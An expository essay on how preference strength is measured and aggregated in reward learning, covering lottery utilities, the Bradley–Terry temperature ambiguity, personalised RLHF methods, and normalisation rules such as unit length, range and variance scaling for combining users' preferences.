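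Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 explanation of caution fits Eva. In Fishburn's illustration, most people refuse an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000, although the bet gains $500 on average. According to Bernoulli, they are prudent because money adds less satisfaction the more of it a person has. Milton Friedman and Savage instead treated the utility curve only as a description of choices under risk.

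John Harsanyi, who used lottery utilities in a theorem about adding up different people's utilities, defended a reading closer to Bernoulli's. He argued that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them, and that a taste for gambling can't distort this measurement. People who satisfy the axioms care only about the outcomes and their probabilities, not about the excitement or dread of the gamble.

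That reply answers the objection about the thrill of gambling, but Finn feels no thrill or dread. He cares only about how satisfied he will end up, and he is cautious about that. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, calls this caution an attitude to intrinsic risk, meaning risk in welfare itself, and argues that lottery utility combines this attitude with welfare. Harsanyi's reading is correct for someone who is neutral towards risk in satisfaction, as Eva is, but the axioms do not require that neutrality.

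### Separating risk from strength

To tell Eva from Finn, we need evidence beyond their choices between money lotteries. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) use a thought experiment with a second good, the yardstick, whose amount is y. Its value adds to the value of money, so a person's riskless preferences depend on f(m) + y, where f(m) is the value of m dollars in units of the yardstick. We can then find f from riskless trades between money and the yardstick. Eva would give up twice as much of the yardstick for her first $100 as for her second, whereas Finn would give up the same amount for each.

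Alaoui and Penta also require that the amount of the yardstick a person has should not affect her choices between money lotteries. Together with the usual axioms, this implies that

u(m, y) = g(f(m) + y)

where g is either a straight line or the curve g(s) = (1 − e^(−αs)) / α, up to a positive multiplier and a constant. The number α measures the attitude to pure risk. It is positive for someone who dislikes risk and zero, with g a straight line, for someone who is neutral. Eva has f(m) = 1 − 2^(−m/100) and α = 0. Finn has f(m) = m/100 and α of about 0.69, which bends his straight line into Eva's curve.

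The formula also shows how much each trait contributes when someone has both. Economists measure risk aversion by −u″/u′, the rate at which the slope of the utility curve falls relative to the slope itself. In this model

−u″/u′ = α f′ − f″/f′

The first term comes from disliking pure risk, and the second from diminishing value. A person who considers $40 halfway in value between nothing and $100, but would accept $25 instead of the coin toss, shows both. This separates the two ideas, but measuring them requires a real good that behaves like the yardstick. Each extra unit of it must be worth the same to a person however much she already has, and the good must not affect her attitude to monetary risk. Alaoui and Penta suggest looking for goods that come close to meeting these conditions.

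*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which lotteries would measure strength without any such help. The main one is that when two bets differ only in what they pay in one event, the strength of the preference between them should not depend on what both pay in the other events. Finn violates this condition. Suppose a coin toss pays him $100 on tails, and someone offers to add $100 on heads. The offer turns the gamble into a sure $100, which raises its cash value to him by about $58.50. If tails pays nothing, the same offer gives him a gamble worth only about $41.50.

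*Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (1994) defends a cardinal utility that has meaning even without risk, and attributes any caution this utility doesn't explain to how a person weights probabilities. Finn's utility would stay proportional to money, but Finn would treat a two-thirds chance of the better outcome as if it were one half. This preserves the older meaning of utility as a measure of how strongly people want things. However, people who weight probabilities this way generally violate the independence axiom, so the approach gives up part of the theorem.

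### What a change of scale leaves alone

Lottery utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number multiplies every expected utility by that number, so their ranking of lotteries stays the same.

Scaling a preference vector to unit length is a change of this kind. Suppose Ana's weighted sum w·r is also her lottery utility. This is an extra assumption, since a ranking of responses doesn't determine how she chooses under risk. With her original weights of (4, −3), response A is worth 100 to her and response B is worth 120. A third response, which scores 50 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity, is worth 20. She is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of the third response, because 0.8×120 + 0.2×20 = 100. Scaling her weights to unit length divides the three values by 5, giving 20, 24 and 4, and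 she is still indifferent at 80% because 0.8×24 + 0.2×4 = 20.

A language model that samples its responses is a lottery over those responses, so Ana would also rank any two finished models in the same order before and after scaling.

Lotteries can show how much more one request matters to a person than another. If Ana prefers a 20% chance of a better answer about mixing medicines to a guaranteed better name for her cat, then the better answer is worth more than five times as much to her as the better name. Dividing all her utilities by 5 preserves that choice, but rescaling each request separately so that both improvements are worth 1 would reverse it.

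Ben's utilities for the same three responses are 10, 12 and 2, so he too is indifferent at 80%. Even if we observed every choice he and Ana would make between lotteries over responses, we could not tell which of them cared more.

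## Whether a learned vector's length shows strong wanting or consistent choosing

The lottery theorem describes someone whose choices never vary, but real people who see the same two responses twice may pick A once and B the next time. Preference vectors estimated from choices are longer for people who choose more consistently. Strong wanting can explain this consistency, since someone with a lot at stake should pick the better response nearly every time, while someone who hardly minds may pick at random. But people also choose consistently because they read carefully, and a record of choices can't show which of the two explains a long vector.

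### Why choices determine only a ratio

Suppose a user compares several pairs of responses. Let dᵢ be the difference between the attribute scores of A and B in pair i, and let zᵢ be 1 if she chose A and −1 if she chose B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of all her choices together is

L(w, τ) = Πᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ w·dᵢ / τ))

Developers estimate w by maximizing this likelihood, which depends on w and the temperature τ only through w/τ. The pairs (w, τ) and (cw, cτ) therefore fit the data equally well for any positive c. More comparisons don't help separate w from τ, because each one adds another factor that depends only on w/τ.

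The usual procedure sets τ to 1 and reports w/τ as if it were w. Ana at a temperature of 10 makes the same choices as Ben at a temperature of 1, so both get the vector (0.4, −0.3). If Ben's temperature is 10, he gets (0.04, −0.03). A user who cares as much as Ana but barely reads the responses, and so has a temperature of 100, would also get (0.04, −0.03).

A perfectly consistent record is harder still to interpret, because lengthening the vector always improves the fit. Suppose Ana makes 20 choices, always picks the response her vector favours, and each utility gap is twice the temperature. The likelihood of her record is about 8%. Doubling the vector's length raises it to 70%, and doubling it again raises it to 99%. The fitted length therefore depends on when training stops, or on any penalty the developer adds to keep the weights small.

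Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring what people want from what they do requires a model of how wants produce behaviour. They cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if a learner infers both the wants and the model from one stream of data, favouring the simplest overall combination, some unsatisfactory solutions will always fit.

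### A convention from robot learning

The same ambiguity arises when people teach robots by comparison. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned how a car should drive from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, partly because people find it hard to give a trajectory a numerical reward. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned rewards for Atari games from 12 demonstrations ranked from worse to better. Their reward was a weighted sum of learned features of the game, and they set its scale by convention, fixing the length of the weight vector at one. They then drew 200,000 weight vectors that were plausible given the rankings.

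They fixed the length so that they could compare predictions of how well a game-playing program would do under each plausible vector. Vectors of different lengths would have put those predictions on different scales. In the game Beam Rider, a program that did nothing had the best average prediction, 102.5 against 57.6 for the best trained player. But its prediction at the fifth percentile was −1,557, against 31.5 for that player, a risk that the average didn't show.

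*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier account of the method, instead scales the weights so their absolute values add up to one. The two conventions can give any particular choice the same probability if τ changes to match, but they can differ on which player is better on average. Suppose two vectors remain equally plausible, one that rewards only shooting and one that rewards shooting and dodging equally. Player X scores 10 lower than player Y on shooting but 27 higher on dodging. With unit lengths, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and X leads by 1 on average. If the weights must add up to one, the second vector becomes (0.5, 0.5), and Y leads by 0.75. Length can therefore matter even for one person choosing between finished options, if the system is unsure of the direction of that person's vector.

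Brown and colleagues interpret the inverse temperature 1/τ as confidence in the preference labels. Under this interpretation, choices are consistent because the labels are reliable, and how much the person cares is not a factor.

### Estimating the temperature separately

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the sum of the weights at one and estimates τ from each user's choices. The method starts with a library of models, each trained to score well on one attribute. It infers a user's weights from comparisons and averages the models' parameters in those proportions, so it can adapt to a new user without further training.

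Fixing the sum of the weights at one lets us recover both the weights and the temperature from w/τ, which the choices determine. The temperature is one divided by the sum of the entries of w/τ, and the weights are w/τ divided by that same sum. With brevity scored instead of verbosity and a true temperature of 10, Ana's w/τ is (0.4, 0.3), so her estimated weights are (0.57, 0.43) and her estimated temperature is 1.4. Ben has the same true temperature and the same estimated weights, but his estimated temperature is 14.

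With enough varied comparisons, the data identify the proportions of the weights and how sharply each person's choices respond to differences in the scores. Shen and colleagues express this sharpness as a temperature, τ. If they had fixed τ at one and let the sum of the weights vary, the same information would have appeared as the size of the weights, and they could have called it strength. Ben's temperature of 14 could equally mean that he is indifferent or that he chooses carelessly.

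Their temperature also depends on which pairs a user saw. They divide each score difference by its largest entry, so differences of (−10, 20) and (−1, 2) both become (−0.5, 1). At a temperature of 10, Ana would pick the briefer response 88% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, but the fitted model must give both the same probability. A user who saw mostly small differences will therefore look more erratic than one who saw mostly large ones.

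The final model uses only the average of the plausible weights, not τ. Erratic choices still affect that average indirectly. They carry less information, so an erratic chooser's weights stay longer near the starting point, where the method weights all the models equally. If the choice model is right, this effect fades as comparisons accumulate.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by a language model. After 100 comparisons per user, the personalised model beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided contests on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. But it won only 28%, 45% and 43% respectively against a maximum-likelihood fit of the same choice model, a fit that uses no prior to pull the weights together. The experiment may have exaggerated the prior's disadvantage, because it kept only choices that came out the same way in both presentation orders,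 which removed much of the inconsistency in the users' choices.

Shen and colleagues also simulated choices from their own model to check its uncertainty estimates for w/τ. The model's 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. Intervals from the prior alone were similarly wide and contained the true values about as often, so 10 or 25 comparisons added little information about how sharply a person chooses.

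### Putting learned rewards on one scale

Differences in length can disrupt training even if nobody interprets them as strength. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that summarises a few of a user's comparisons as a hidden variable and uses it to score options for that user. The learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users, which made it harder to train one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to serve them all.

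Poddar and colleagues say that comparisons carry no information about the scale of rewards. They note that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. But the gap is the same in both pairs, and a wider gap would change the Bradley–Terry probability. The scale is more likely undetermined because the simulated users in their maze task chose without error, always preferring the position closer to their goal. Such choices put no upper limit on the scale.

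Their remedy replaces each raw reward with a number between 0 and 1, the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data. This produced a higher success rate in the maze than the raw rewards did. Dividing each user's rewards by their average failed badly, but dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well in the maze and, in a robot-arm task, about as well as the probabilities. Some household tasks needed no rescaling because the robot only had to choose the location with the highest reward.

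The remedy bounds the rewards but doesn't make them equally strong. Suppose three responses are worth 100, 120 and 20 to Ana and 10, 12 and 2 to Ben, with a temperature of 10 for both. If we average each response's chances of being chosen over each of the other two, Ana's new rewards are 0.56, 0.94 and 0.00, and Ben's are 0.57, 0.64 and 0.29. Ana's range was ten times Ben's and is now 2.7 times Ben's. Unlike scaling to unit length, the remedy also changes the relative sizes of her rewards. The response worth 100 was 80% of the way from the worst to the best, and is now 59% of the way. Ana was indifferent between that response and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best one and otherwise the worst, but under the new rewards even a 70% chance would be better than that response.

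### Letting the strength vary

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) model variation in the fitted strength. In DPO, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers a response is a logistic function of (λ/τ)Δ, where Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of writing that response instead of the other. Developers set λ/τ once for the whole dataset, often at 0.1. Imai and colleagues instead draw it from a log-normal or gamma distribution, whose shape they learn along with the language model.

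They call the number they draw "preference strength" and argue that the method gives weakly held preferences less influence. But the formula averages over the same distribution for every comparison, so it can't identify which preferences are weak. Two comparisons with the same Δ have the same effect on training, whoever made them. The method does reduce the influence of surprising labels. Suppose λ/τ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, and an annotator picks a response that training has made much less likely, with Δ = −10. That label has only about 15% of the effect on training that it would have with λ/τ fixed at the average of 0.275.

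A higher λ/τ steers the model less, keeping it closer to where it began, even though Imai and colleagues associate a higher λ/τ with stronger preferences. If annotators choose a response 73% of the time, the best-fitting model's odds of writing it are about 22,000 times the starting odds when λ/τ is 0.1, but only about 7 times when λ/τ is 0.5.

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The trained model won this often:

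| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69% | 72% | 58% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 72% | 74% | 55% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO throughout, though its gain was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version did significantly better than DPO with Pythia on PRISM and Community Alignment, but significantly worse with both models on Anthropic HH, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both versions started with the same average strength, so the large gap between them on Anthropic HH suggests that the results depend heavily on the shape of the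 distribution or how training handles it, not just on allowing strength to vary.

The learned spread of strengths shrank quickly on Anthropic HH but stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment, which draw on more varied annotators. Imai and colleagues take this as evidence that strength varies more in those datasets. But their model assumes that all annotators share one idea of quality and differ only in how sharply they respond to it. If some annotators want detail and others want brevity, their conflicting choices may also widen the fitted distribution.

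### When people overlook a difference

The temperature can also change from one comparison to the next. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of choosing A as η + g/τ, where g is how much better A would seem to the person after full consideration, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the more familiar format. The temperature τ is high when the difference is hard to notice. An even split of choices can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that most people miss. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap.

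Xing proves that only the sum η + g/τ can be learned from choices, not its separate parts. Even with no default tendency and a known temperature, inattention slows learning. With Ben's gap of 2 and a temperature of 10, any method needs at least 82 choices to tell which response he prefers with less than a 5% chance of error. For Ana, whose gap is 20, the minimum is 2.

If attention varied only between people, it would change each vector's length but not its direction. Attention that varies between comparisons can also change the ranking. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. Every majority favours the better option, yet the fitted model ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

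Unit vectors have this problem too. Suppose Ana's choices respond to differences in helpfulness only half as strongly as they should, because helpfulness takes effort to check while verbosity is obvious. Her fitted weights will be proportional to (2, −3) instead of (4, −3), and dividing by the length won't correct their ratio.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, would add up to zero apart from sampling error. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the pattern unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The discrepancy is real but small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause. Xing acknowledges that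 pooling different prompts and voters can also produce it. The test would also not detect inattention that affected every pair equally, because that only raises the temperature.

### Whether the length is only noise

A defender of unit vectors could reply that the length should be thrown away because it mixes how much people care with how carefully they read, which pairs they saw and when training stopped. If a developer kept the length, careful readers would get more strongly personalised models than careless readers, regardless of how strongly either group felt.

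This is a good argument against treating the fitted length as strength of wanting, but it doesn't show that the length is noise. Noise would average out as data accumulated, but if Ben's choices stay close to even, his fitted vector will still be short after 10,000 comparisons. Its length reflects a stable fact about his choices, even if the cause is unclear.

Ben's choices may be near-even because he doesn't mind much, or because he cares a great deal but reads carelessly. The difference matters more as data accumulate. After 20 choices, a developer should personalise his model only slightly under either explanation, because he may not mind and his direction is still uncertain. After 10,000 choices, his direction is clear, and the model should follow it fully if he cares a great deal but still stay near its default if he doesn't. Giving every user a unit vector and the same KL penalty amounts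 to assuming the second explanation for everyone. A developer unwilling to assume this could store the fitted length separately and decide how to use it once better evidence arrives.

### Evidence that could separate them

Showing Ben the same pair many times would measure how random his choices are, but it wouldn't separate strong wanting from consistent choosing, because the share of times he picks A depends only on his utility gap divided by his temperature.

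Varying something else the user cares about, such as waiting time, could separate strong wanting from consistent choosing. Suppose each minute of waiting lowers utility by 2 units for both Ana and Ben. If Ana's temperature is 10 and Ben's is 1, both have fitted weights of (0.4, −0.3) on helpfulness and verbosity, but the fitted weight on a minute's wait is −0.2 for Ana and −2 for Ben. Dividing one fitted weight by another cancels the temperature, so we learn that Ana would wait two minutes for a point of helpfulness and Ben only 12 seconds. Money could serve the same purpose as waiting time. Comparing the two users still requires a shared unit, here the utility lost by waiting a minute. The temperature must also be the same for both attributes, which may not be true because a wait is easier to notice than a factual error.

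Researchers can also collect evidence beyond the choice itself. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022) let people answer with a slider instead of a strict choice. Response times and eye movements may help too. To test for inattention, Xing suggests experiments that vary how much time, information or AI assistance evaluators have. If Ben's choices become more decisive once he has time to check the facts, at least some of his apparent indifference was inattention. If his choices still split almost evenly after he has checked every claim, he probably doesn't mind much which response he gets.

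## Relative utilitarianism and the same scale for everyone

In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that science has no way to compare different people's satisfactions, and concluded that such comparisons are value judgements. A developer who trains one model for many users has to make these comparisons anyway, because any way of combining the users' preferences gives each user some weight. Scaling every preference vector to unit length is one way to set those weights, and economists have argued about similar methods since the 1950s.

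### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few assumptions make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of a planner who chooses for the group. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody in the group is. Then the planner's utility must have the form

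U(x) = c + a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

where uᵢ is person i's lottery utility, aᵢ is that person's weight and c is a constant.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove this in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* by looking at options that depend on one another. Suppose everyone's utility for option D equals their utility for A, plus their utility for B, minus their utility for C. Then everyone is indifferent between a coin toss for A or B and a coin toss for C or D. The planner must be indifferent too, so the planner's utility satisfies U(D) = U(A) + U(B) − U(C). A weighted sum of people's utilities preserves every equality of this kind, but multiplying their utilities together generally does not.

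The theorem does not determine the weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10 and divide that person's weight by 10, the planner's ranking stays the same. Setting every weight to one therefore determines the planner's ranking only once someone has chosen a unit for each person's utilities.

### Three users and one change

Suppose three people share an assistant whose responses vary in detail and humour. Grace is caring for a sick relative and needs full instructions, so her weights on detail and humour are (10, 0). Hugo and Ines find detail slightly tedious and enjoy a joke, so each has weights (−0.6, 0.8). For now, suppose the weights are in the same unit for all three people.

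The three vectors add up to (8.8, 1.6). If a developer makes responses one point more detailed and leaves humour unchanged, Grace gains 10 while Hugo and Ines lose 0.6 each. The total rises by 8.8, so the change passes.

Scaling to unit length turns Grace's vector into (1, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged, since they already have length one. The sum is now (−0.2, 1.6), so the same change lowers the total by 0.2 and fails. In Harsanyi's formula, the developer has given Grace a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1. The change passes only if Grace's weight is above 0.12, because her gain of 10 has to outweigh the others' combined loss of 1.2.

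The order of adding and scaling matters. If the developer adds the original vectors and then scales the total, the result is (0.98, 0.18), which ranks all responses exactly as (8.8, 1.6) does, because scaling the total divides everyone's contribution by the same number. Under a KL penalty, the shorter vector would steer the model less, but a smaller λ would make up for that. No choice of λ can undo the reversal caused by scaling each person's vector before adding.

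### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism chooses the weights by giving every person's utilities the same range. It replaces each person's utility for an option x with

(u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

and then adds the results. Everyone's worst option scores 0 and everyone's best scores 1. People who are indifferent between all the options score 0 throughout.

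The best-known argument for this rule, in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the social ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates what this excludes with two people who have utilities of 1 and 0 for option F, 0 and 1 for option G, and the same utility α for option H. If α is 0.99, H gives both people nearly everything they want, and if α is 0.01, it gives them almost nothing. Arrow's condition requires the same social ranking in both cases, since each person still ranks H in the middle.

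Dhillon and Mertens replaced this condition with a weaker one about redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is just as good for everyone. The social ranking of the remaining options must not depend on what people think of redundant ones, but it may depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, as measured by lotteries. Dhillon and Mertens proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions. Karni had derived the rule from other axioms a year earlier, and further derivations have since come from Segal and from Börgers and Choo. Brandl extended the rule to people who disagree about probabilities, by averaging their beliefs and adding up their rescaled utilities.

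Peitler and Schlag's proof makes it easier to see where the equal ranges come from. Suppose each person has an option that is best for them and worst for everybody else. The axioms imply that an impartial planner is indifferent between these options. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, the weighted total for each option is the favoured person's weight, so the weights must all be equal.

Someone who believes strength of preference is comparable between people can reject that indifference. If Grace's best option saves her relative and Hugo's best option is hearing a good joke, a planner who knew this would not toss a coin between them. The axioms allow the planner to use only each person's preferences between lotteries, and the planner cannot tell from those preferences that Grace has more at stake.

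### Which options set the scale

The rule also needs a set of options from which to take the best and the worst. Peitler and Schlag characterise two versions, one using only the currently available options and the other using every option possible in the setting. They illustrate the difference with an example from Pearce, in which a planner must choose between X and Y for five children. Four get 1,001 toys under X and 1,000 under Y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which Y would cure.

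If only X and Y set the scale, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so X wins by four to one and the fifth child dies. Now suppose the scale also includes, for each of the other four, a possible outcome in which that child dies. If death scores 0 and losing one toy lowers a child's score by 0.001, the four healthy children together lose 0.004 under Y, while the sick child gains about 1, so Y wins easily. Relative utilitarianism can therefore reflect desperate need, provided that the scale includes comparably bad outcomes for everyone else.

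Rescaling separately for each decision can also make a group's choices form a cycle. When there are only two options, rescaling gives everyone's preference the same strength, so the decision becomes a majority vote. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, the group chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A sum of unit vectors can't produce such a cycle, because every decision uses the same total. GRPO, the training method that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt's group of responses, also rescales separately for each decision.

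With a scale that covers many options, an option that nobody would choose can still change the outcome. Suppose Jon and Kim have these utilities:

| Option | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | −10 | 0 |

Without D, the rescaled utilities add up to 1 for A, 1.1 for B and 1 for C, so B wins. D is worse than B for both people, but including it doubles Jon's range, which halves the value of each of his units. The totals become 1 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.5 for C, so Kim could get her favourite option, C, by having D added to the list.

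Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called rescaling from 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. They propose setting the ends of each person's scale by their best and worst undominated options. An option is undominated if no other option makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Since D is dominated, B then wins whether or not D is on the list. Dhillon and Mertens instead avoided the problem by assuming that the set already contains everyone's best and worst conceivable options.

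Adding options doesn't affect unit-length scaling as it does range scaling, because a vector's length depends only on its weights. But the weights, and therefore the length, depend on the units of the attribute scores, so switching from range scaling to unit length replaces one arbitrary influence with another.

### Range, variance and length

Unit length and range scaling can disagree about the three users. Suppose detail and humour can each independently take any value from 0 to 100. A user's range is then 100 times the sum of their weights on the two features, ignoring minus signs. The range is 1,000 for Grace and 140 for each of the others, so dividing by it gives Grace 0.14 times Hugo's weight. This is above the threshold of 0.12, so the extra detail passes under range scaling.

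In this setting, range scaling is equivalent to making the absolute values of each user's weights sum to one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats this scaling and scaling to unit length as equivalent descriptions of a person's preferences. Both give one person the same ranking of the options, but here they lead to opposite decisions for a group.

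Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of the range. They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories when unsure which is right, but they offer the method for comparing people too. For a user with two weights, the variance across responses is

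Var(w·r) = w₁² Var(r₁) + w₂² Var(r₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂)

If the attributes are uncorrelated and each has variance one, the variance of the utility is w₁² + w₂², the squared length of w, so scaling to unit length is the same as scaling to unit variance.

The two methods coincide for all users only if the attributes are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have variances Var(r₁) and Var(r₂), so both must equal one. The unit vector (0.71, 0.71) then has variance 1 + Cov(r₁, r₂), so the covariance must be zero. With more attributes, the same argument applies to every pair. If the attributes are uncorrelated and share some other variance, the two methods differ only by a factor common to everyone, which can't change a decision.

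Real attributes rarely meet these conditions. For example, helpful responses tend to be long. If detailed responses tend to be less funny, Hugo's two wishes are usually both met or both unmet, so his utility varies more and variance scaling shrinks his vector. If detailed responses tend to be funnier, his wishes conflict, so his utility varies less and variance scaling lengthens his vector. The table shows how this changes Grace's weight. The variance rows assume that both attributes have a variance of one.

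| Scaling before adding | Grace's weight, if Hugo and Ines each have 1 | One more point of detail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Passes |
| Unit length | 0.10 | Fails |
| Range, both attributes from 0 to 100 | 0.14 | Passes |
| Variance, correlation 0 | 0.10 | Fails |
| Variance, correlation −0.6 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Variance, correlation 0.6 | 0.07 | Fails |

Variance scaling also depends on which responses we count and how often. A natural choice is the responses that the starting model writes to typical prompts, but then a different starting model would give the same users different weights.

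### Equal say

People usually defend these methods as fair. Sen objected in 1970 that the 0-to-1 rule has no special claim to fairness, since one could just as well give everybody's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules are clearly worse than others at giving everyone an equal say. Suppose one person likes nine options equally and hates the tenth, while another loves one option and is indifferent between the other nine. Their preferences are mirror images, so they should count equally. Under Sen's alternative, the gap between best and worst is 1/9 for the first person and 1 for the second.

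Range scaling passes that test but, according to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, fails another. Suppose one user finds 50 of 100 responses equally acceptable and the other 50 equally unacceptable. A second user rates 98 responses the same, one much better and one much worse. Range scaling gives both users the same gap between best and worst. But for the first user, that full gap separates the two responses in about half of all pairs, while the second user rates both responses the same in almost all pairs, so the first has far more influence over ordinary decisions. Variance scaling compensates by making the second user's gap about seven times as large as the first's.

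They also give a geometric argument for equalising variance. A user's utilities for n responses form a point in n-dimensional space. A user who is indifferent between all the responses lies on the line where all n utilities are equal, and has no influence on the group's choice. The straight-line distance from a user's point to that line is proportional to the standard deviation of the user's utilities, so equal variance puts everyone equally far from indifference. Unit length also equalises a straight-line distance, but in the space of weights rather than utilities.

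The argument relies on measuring distance in a straight line. If we measure by the largest single difference instead, the same reasoning supports range scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider straight-line distance more natural because it treats all directions alike, and they support variance scaling with a second argument. Suppose we know nothing about how influence is divided among theories, and we slightly increase one theory's share. Variance scaling is the only method under which this improves the expected outcome by the same amount for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards. This makes variance scaling the best supported of these methods if the aim is equal influence, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences are equally strong.

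Equal scales also stop people from gaining influence by inflating their numbers, which Aziz lists as one of the reasons for rescaling in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019). If a system that hands out items requires each person's reported values to add up to a fixed total, claiming more for one item means claiming less for another. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) proves that under such a rule, a person who wants only one item cannot lie without risking a worse result. But with three or more items, knowing what one other person will report can be enough for someone to lie safely.

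Two of the three users, Hugo and Ines, could oppose detail more strongly by reporting (−1, 0), but they would lose their influence over humour. No scaling method removes every incentive to lie. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the only methods that never reward lying and always reach an undominated outcome are dictatorial.

Raw numbers can also give some people more influence for reasons unrelated to how much they care. If a developer estimated Grace's vector from her choices, its length might only reflect how carefully she reads. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay, totals $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price, so the raw sum favours the single price.

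If we instead divide each group's surplus by the most it could receive, students and adults both score 0.25 with separate prices. With a single price, students score 0.06 and adults 0.33. Separate prices therefore give the higher total if the groups are equally large. The rescaling favours students only because their largest possible surplus is smaller, and it doesn't measure how much a dollar matters to them. A dollar may well matter more to a student, in which case the rescaled sum comes closer to comparing what people care about.

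### The mild and the desperate

Giving everyone the same range is hardest to defend when people's needs differ greatly. Over a fixed set of options, someone choosing between slightly different desserts has the same range as someone choosing between life and death. A wider set of options can separate the two cases, as with the sick child, but the best and worst outcomes in that set still count equally for everyone.

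Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that if people's utilities have upper and lower limits, anyone who defines well-being as the satisfaction of preferences must compare people by setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. The argument does not rely on fairness. If well-being is preference satisfaction, utility only records how high an outcome stands in a person's ranking. When two people both get the worst outcome they can conceive of, neither has any preference satisfied, so calling one worse off would require appealing to something else, such as suffering. The same reasoning applies when both get the best outcome they can conceive of.

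Hausman doesn't recommend the 0-to-1 rule. It makes people who can imagine great bliss count as worse off than less imaginative people in the same circumstances, because their actual lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. He concludes that the definition of well-being is wrong. Weintraub, in a critical note of the same title, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. Weintraub also disputes the principle that an account of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, since that principle would count against other plausible accounts too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the claim that the 0-to-1 rule is the only possible comparison, and variance scaling is a coherent alternative that uses the same lottery utilities.

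The philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster shows why people might want a cap on strength even if strength is comparable between people. The monster gets so much more utility from every resource than anyone else that maximising total utility would give it everything. A common scale prevents this, because even if Grace's weight on detail were 10,000, her unit vector would still be (1, 0). The cap applies in the same way whether the large number comes from a monster, an exaggerator or someone with a sick relative, and applying it doesn't require knowing which.

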